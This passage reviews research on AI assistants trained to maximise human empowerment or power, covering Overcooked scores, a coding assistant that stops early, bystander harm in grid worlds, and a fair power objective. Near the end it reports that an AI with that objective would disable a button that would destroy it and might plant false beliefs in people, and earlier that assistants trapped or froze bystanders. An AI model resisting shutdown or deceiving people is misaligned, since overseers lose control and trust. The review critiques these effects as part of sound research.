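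*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, by Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), uses effective empowerment instead. It proves a link between effective empowerment and reward, but the proof assumes that a person is equally likely to want any state, so it doesn't cover the hall with the switches.

The main test was Overcooked, a cooking game in which the assistant worked with a program that imitated human players. The scores were:

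| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Reward inference | Variance of states | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The other trained assistants barely beat the random one, if at all, so the random assistant is the more informative comparison. Effective empowerment scored 21 to 40% higher than the random assistant. In one game, the assistant waited for its partner to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another to it, although a different pot was nearly full. It was following its partner's lead, which is pleasant in an assistant but not always the fastest way to cook.

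No real people took part in the study. The authors also warn that, even with better estimates, an assistant that maximised people's empowerment might oppose goals that reduce their options. For example, it might try to prevent a couple from having a child because they could then travel to fewer places.

### A coding assistant that stops early

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, by Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), applies the idea to programmers. Coding assistants often start a long block of code well, then make a decision the programmer would have made differently. Ellis and colleagues trained an assistant to finish the predictable part and stop.

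The training examples come from existing programs. Starting at a random point in a program, a language model calculates the probability of each successive piece of text, and the example ends just before their combined probability drops below a threshold. If the threshold is 80% and the next four pieces have probabilities of 99%, 95%, 90% and 50%, the first three have a combined probability of 85% and all four have 42%. The assistant therefore learns to suggest the first three pieces and leave the fourth to the programmer.

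The connection with empowerment is loose. Predictable text carries little information about the future, so writing it gives the programmer little influence. But unpredictable text may not give them much influence either, since a variable's name can be hard to guess and still make no difference to what the program does.

Eighteen people spent 15 minutes with this assistant and 15 with an untrained model limited to 20 tokens per suggestion, without knowing which was which.

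| | Trained assistant | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred by | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The preference is fairly clear for such a small study. The reported p-value of 0.015 comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give 0.03. The trained assistant's suggestions also seemed more relevant to 61% of participants, but that could easily be due to chance.

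Although the trained assistant's acceptance rate was higher, these averages imply that each person accepted fewer of its suggestions, about 17 compared with 21 from the untrained model. Each person also dismissed about 120 fewer suggestions from the trained assistant, so the benefit was mostly fewer interruptions. The study cannot show whether empowerment was essential to this, because it did not include another assistant trained to make short suggestions.

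Ellis and colleagues did make that comparison with a language model in the programmer's role. On 554 competitive programming problems, their assistant led to more correct programs than assistants trained to write the next 10 or 20 tokens. Competitive programming problems are short and self-contained, and the method might need a better predictor for everyday code.

### Harm to bystanders

Anyone who maximises empowerment has to decide whose. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, put a bystander in the grid world along with the user and trained the assistant to help only the user. They counted how often this left the bystander with less empowerment than an assistant that acted at random. Each row of the table covers 100 random layouts:

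| What the assistant can do | Maximises user's empowerment | Infers user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from a distance | 31% | 58% |
| Also freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Some assistants stood on the square the bystander was trying to reach. Others left the bystander trapped in a corner because the user never needed to go there. Empowerment did better than goal inference in every row, but the difference was statistically significant only in the last two. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant that infers the user's goal treats the bystander as interference and freezes her. The empowerment calculation assumes that the bystander moves at random, so it gives the assistant less reason to stop her.

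These rates don't carry over directly to other settings, because the program that generated the layouts put boxes around the user at the start so that she needed help. The rates also depend on the comparison with a random assistant. A random assistant that can freeze people presumably does so sometimes, which lowers the standard in the last row and may partly explain the 27%.

One possible fix is for the assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In a separate set of layouts, 106 had a bystander who lost empowerment when the assistant served only the user. Maximising the sum raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached her own goals less often.

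### Power as the ability to attain goals

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a different quantity for an assistant to maximise. For each goal $g$ on a long list, the AI system estimates the probability $C_g(s)$ that the person would attain it if she tried, with later success counting for less. Her power is

$$I_h(s)=\log_2\sum_g C_g(s)^{\zeta},$$

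where $\zeta$ is greater than 1 and Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. Someone who can choose with certainty among four goals has 2 bits of power. The exponent rewards reliability. With $\zeta=2$, two certain goals give 1 bit, while four goals with a 50% chance each give 0.

This quantity handles both counterexamples correctly. In the hall, power is 2 bits when the doors are open, and no goal is attainable when they are locked. Swapping the two commands lowers every goal's probability from 90% to 0%. The floor $B$ in the chain rises with this power, so an assistant that increases a person's power also increases how much goal revelation the theorem guarantees.

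Power also depends on how well people handle the options the assistant offers. Heitzig and Potham assume that people make more mistakes as a menu gets longer. For someone whose most likely choice is about seven times as probable as any other option, the best menu has six or seven entries, whereas an assistant that maximised empowerment would keep adding options. In one of their examples, when people give the wrong command 10% of the time, the power-maximising assistant asks for confirmation once before acting.

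For several people, they combine the individual values so that the least powerful count most:

$$P(s)=-\log_2\sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h(s)}$$

In this formula, $h$ runs over the people and $\xi$ sets how strongly the formula protects the weakest. Suppose $\xi=1$ and a user and a bystander have 1 bit each, so that $P=0$. If an assistant raises the user to 3 bits and reduces the bystander to 0, the sum of their powers rises from 2 bits to 3, but $P$ falls to −0.17. No gain for the user, however large, could make up for the bystander's loss of 1 bit, whereas any gain above 1 bit would do so if we simply added up empowerment.

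This proposal has only theoretical support, and some of the behavior it predicts is unwelcome. An AI system with this objective would usually let people pause it but would disable a button that would destroy it, because its destruction would permanently deprive people of its help. It might also give people false beliefs about one another if that helped them coordinate. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), an earlier version of the proposal, lists the same side effects and suggests a penalty to discourage such deception.

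Both papers question whether these effects are undesirable, since they occur only when they increase human power as the formula measures it. This defence is weak because Heitzig and Potham expect the formula to miss important aspects of power, and the ability to shut down an AI system permanently is a plausible example.

The proposal also gives up part of empowerment's appeal because, although the assistant does not need to know which goal a person has, it needs a list of possible goals and a model of how she would pursue each one. Effective empowerment needs only a record of what people did and what happened next. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that an AI system could exploit the choice of goals on the list. One way would presumably be to favour goals that are easy to satisfy. Heitzig and Potham suggest a compromise in which the assistant starts with every goal on the list and gives more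 weight to those the person seems to have. The more it relies on those weights, the more it risks repeating the failure in Du and colleagues' grid world, where the assistant put a block on the one square the person was trying to reach.
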